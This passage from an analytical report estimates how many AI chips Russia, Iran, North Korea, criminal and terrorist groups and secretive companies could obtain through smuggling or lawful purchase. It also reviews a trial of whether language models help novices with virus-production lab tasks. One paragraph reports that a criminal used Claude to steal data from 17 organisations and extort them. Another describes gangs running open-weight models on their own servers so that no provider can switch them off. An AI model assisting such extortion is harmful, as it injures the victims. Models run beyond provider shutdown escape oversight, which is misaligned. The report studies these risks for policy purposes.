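| 100,000 | $6–8 billion | $15–17 billion | $105 million |

The electricity column is based on H100s and a power price of eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose servers, network equipment and storage add a quarter to the price of the H100s, and ten engineers, each paid $200,000 a year, look after 1,000 of them. The first year would then cost about $78 million to $103 million, nearly all of it for hardware. The quoted price for B300s includes complete servers, but the buyer still has to link them.

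No known seller has offered anything like 100,000 chips to a small state, so the last row is mostly theoretical. For small numbers of chips, renting is often better than buying. In April a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan (about $27,000) a month on a one-year contract, and three years of rent would have equaled the purchase price.

### Russia

The best evidence of AI chips reaching Russia in quantity comes from Bloomberg's analysis of trade data. A Mumbai pharmaceutical company sold more than 1,000 Dell servers with H100s to Russian companies between April and August 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia*. Multiplayer.it's *La Russia avrebbe violato le leggi sull'export USA* names the company as Shreya Life Sciences, values the servers at about $300 million and says they reached India through Malaysia. Indian law doesn't prohibit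 such sales.

Each server of this model holds eight GPUs, so 1,000 servers would hold 8,000, more than four times as many as Hao Global got into China. At $300 million, each GPU would have cost $37,500, about the per-GPU price of an H100 server at the time. Some of the servers may have held AMD chips, which Multiplayer.it also mentions. If all the GPUs were H100s, they could provide slightly more than GPT-4's training compute in 90 days.

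Russia also has chips that it bought lawfully. In 2021 the Russian internet company Yandex announced three supercomputers with a total of about 3,800 A100s, equal to some 1,200 H100s. Together with the Dell servers, that makes about 9,000 H100e, within the range of 5,000 to 54,000 for training a model as good as last year's best. But the Dell servers went to more than one company, and nobody has shown that they all run in one cluster.

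More recent evidence consists mostly of advertisements. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* describes a WireScreen study of Foshan Runli Technology, a Chinese dealer with a Russian-language Telegram channel. On 12 October 2026 Runli offered 80 B300 servers, which would hold 640 GPUs, or 1,600 H100 equivalents. It said the servers were in Malaysia and could be shipped to Russia through Hong Kong. Trade records show that Runli had sent servers and semiconductors to Russian companies, including a defence supplier, but they don't identify the processors. WireScreen could not confirm that any restricted Nvidia chips had arrived.

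Since 19 November, a dealer has needed a US licence even to transfer such servers within Malaysia. Runli told its followers that stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed legal re-export. Sending that stock to Russia without a licence was already illegal. The same rule may make chips easier to find elsewhere. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers have put on the market thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. These sales can be lawful, but a dishonest intermediary could buy some of the chips for an embargoed country.

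Figures for all Nvidia products are a poor guide to AI computing. LB.ua's *Росія закупила продукції Nvidia на понад 100 млн євро в обхід санкцій* (2026) summarises findings by the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since February 2022 from over 300 suppliers, most of which made only one delivery. The total doesn't separate data-centre chips from gaming cards. It is also much smaller than the value of the Dell servers, perhaps because customs records list those under Dell's name. Investigators would find it hard to stop so many small suppliers one by one.

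Ordinary microchips reach Russia in far greater numbers. Dagens PS's *Nvidia-chip hittat i rysk kryssningsrobot trots sanktionerna* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapon systems. One of them was an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in an S-71M cruise missile. The module is a small computer for robots and cameras, and it can help a missile recognise its target. Anyone can buy one from an electronics dealer. Its presence in the missile shows that Russia can obtain Western electronics for its weapons, but Jetson Orin modules can't train a large model.

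Money is unlikely to stop Russia from building a cluster of several thousand GPUs. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put Russia's military spending at $149 billion in 2024, and 10,000 H100e at the November B300 price would cost about 1% of that. WireScreen notes that Russia isn't developing frontier models and that its AI industry is far behind those of China and the United States. Advanced chips in Russia mainly serve the defence industry, where design work and simulation may need the same servers as AI. Russia would probably find it harder to gather enough chips and skilled engineers on one project than to buy the chips.

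### Iran

There is much less evidence of AI chips in Iran. A Shenzhen trader told the Washington Post that Russians and Iranians had been buying Nvidia chips from him for the past four or five years, but the Post gave no quantities or models. Iran's best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, ran at about 0.56 petaflops when the government unveiled it in 2021. About 17 H100s, each with a peak double-precision speed of 34 teraflops, would match that.

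Iran has also bought the results of computing done by others. Its Revolutionary Guard agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of a Chinese-built satellite, according to Iranian military documents obtained by the Financial Times and described in Gulf News' *American chips, Iranian strikes*. The satellite photographed American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan before and after Iranian attacks in March 2026. China's foreign ministry denied the report.

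The satellite's maker, Chang Guang, had trained a model to recognise aircraft, ships and other objects in its images. NDTV Profit's *How Nvidia Chips Ended Up Helping A Satellite* reports that the training used 16 A800s, equal to about five H100s. Tesari, a private intelligence firm, found the link and shared its records with CNBC, which reported that it was unclear whether the model had analysed the images linked to the attacks. Nvidia says it followed the rules of the time when it supplied chips to Chinese customers. If Iran did use the model, it needed no smuggled chips, and stricter controls on large shipments would not have prevented this.

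The satellite money could instead have bought about 460 to 610 smuggled H100s. SIPRI put Iran's military spending at $7.9 billion in 2024. A thousand H100s would cost about 1% of that, and B300s with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would cost about a fifth at November's price. Iran could afford hundreds of chips, perhaps a thousand or two, but it would also need suppliers willing to ship there and a site that its enemies would not bomb. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, satellites could easily miss a cluster of 1,000 H100s, but an informant could reveal it.

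### North Korea

North Korean scientists reveal some of their hardware in academic papers. Kim Min-jung, of South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, studied AI papers published between 2023 and 2026 by researchers at Kim Il Sung University and other state institutions. According to 羅 (2026), in *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡*, the researchers had used Nvidia's Tesla P100 and GeForce RTX 2070 and a Qualcomm phone processor, all released between 2016 and 2018, for work on speech and neural networks. Kim concluded that North Korea has at least laboratory servers and consumer graphics cards, but not necessarily a large AI facility.

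These chips would run a model like K2 poorly. A P100 has about a fiftieth of an H100's 16-bit speed and 16 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 32 of them just to hold K2's parameters. Two could hold DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at 4 bits. Published papers may understate what the country owns, because its military would be unlikely to disclose better hardware.

In an earlier report, described in 세계일보's *국가안보전략연구원 “北 연구자들 엔비디아 GPU 다수 활용...군사용 전용 가능성*, Kim suspected that the chips came through private brokers in China, companies registered in third countries, and shipping and banking channels in South-East Asia, and were partly paid for in cryptocurrency. Kim warned that North Korea will find it easier to get powerful GPUs as China's own black market grows. That is plausible, because a few servers would be a tiny part of the Chinese trade, and a broker who already sells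 to Iranians might not look closely at a buyer's nationality.

North Korea has the money to buy smuggled chips. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. At $60,000 to $80,000 each, that sum would buy 19,000 to 25,000 H100s, though the thieves first have to launder it and the government has other uses for it. Importing modern servers and keeping them running is probably harder than paying for them. North Korean hackers working abroad can avoid that problem by renting servers or using commercial AI services there.

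### Criminals, terrorists and secretive companies

CNAS named terrorist and criminal groups among the possible customers for smuggled chips, but no known smuggling case leads to such a group. Criminals in most countries don't need a smuggler, because they can lawfully buy a server through an ordinary company, rent one, or use somebody else's AI account. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its Claude model, running on Anthropic's chips, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

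A provider can close such an account once it notices the abuse. A gang that fears this could spend about $500,000 on a server of H200s, at the Xi'an university's price, and run an open-weight model that nobody else can switch off. Larger gangs could afford dozens of these servers. But while they can still find new uses for the first one, they are more likely to lack skilled people than chips.

A terrorist group might get a server for the same price but would find it harder to use. It would need electricity, a technician and a place where the police wouldn't find the equipment. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had plenty of money, trained scientists and its own laboratories. Its attack killed more than a dozen people, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. The sect had far more resources than most terrorist groups, and a lack of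 computing power was not one of its main problems.

A private company outside the embargoed countries can work in secret on a much larger scale, because it can buy thousands of GPUs legally and has to hide only what it does with them. In China, many technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions, according to The Standard. A secret training run on 10,000 GPUs would still leave invoices and power contracts, and it could be exposed by an unhappy employee or a cloud provider that checks its customers.

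| Actor | Plausible scale | What probably limits it first |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Thousands of H100e | Bringing chips and engineers together |
| Iran | Hundreds | Reliable suppliers and a safe site |
| North Korea | Tens to hundreds | Importing and maintaining modern servers |
| Criminal groups | Rented access, or a few servers | Skilled people |
| Terrorist groups | One server | Skills, materials and secrecy |
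| Companies acting secretly | Thousands, perhaps tens of thousands | Employees and business records |

Only the estimate for Russia is based on reported bulk deliveries of AI chips. The others are judgements from prices, budgets and scattered reports, and could be too low if a government has bought chips without anyone noticing.

### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

If a group can run a strong model on one server, the next question is how much the model helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this directly for biology, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they attempted five laboratory tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Some participants could use leading AI models, while the rest relied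 on the internet.

The main measure of success was completing the core steps of that work. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

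The participants used models running in the developers' data centres, so more GPUs would hardly have helped them. Most failed because they could not do the laboratory work, even with advice. This is good evidence that a lack of computing power wasn't what held novices back in 2025. It is weaker evidence that AI gave no help, since the range includes more than a doubling of the success rate, and comparing four people with five shows very little.

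The main reason not to rely on the result today is that the models were nearly a year and a half old by December 2026. Open-weight models lag the frontier by four to nine months, so the best of them should now be more capable than anything the participants used, and they fit on one server. A trial with current models could come out differently. A group with trained biologists might also get more from an AI model than novices do, because biologists can carry out the advice and recognise mistakes.

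Computing power is more likely to limit a hacking group than a biological weapons programme, because a model can do much of the hacking itself. An attacker with more GPUs can run more agents without hiring anyone, while work on biological weapons also requires practical skills such as handling cells. Even so, a better model can be more useful than extra copies of a weaker one, as Kimi K3's poor result in the browser-flaw test suggests.
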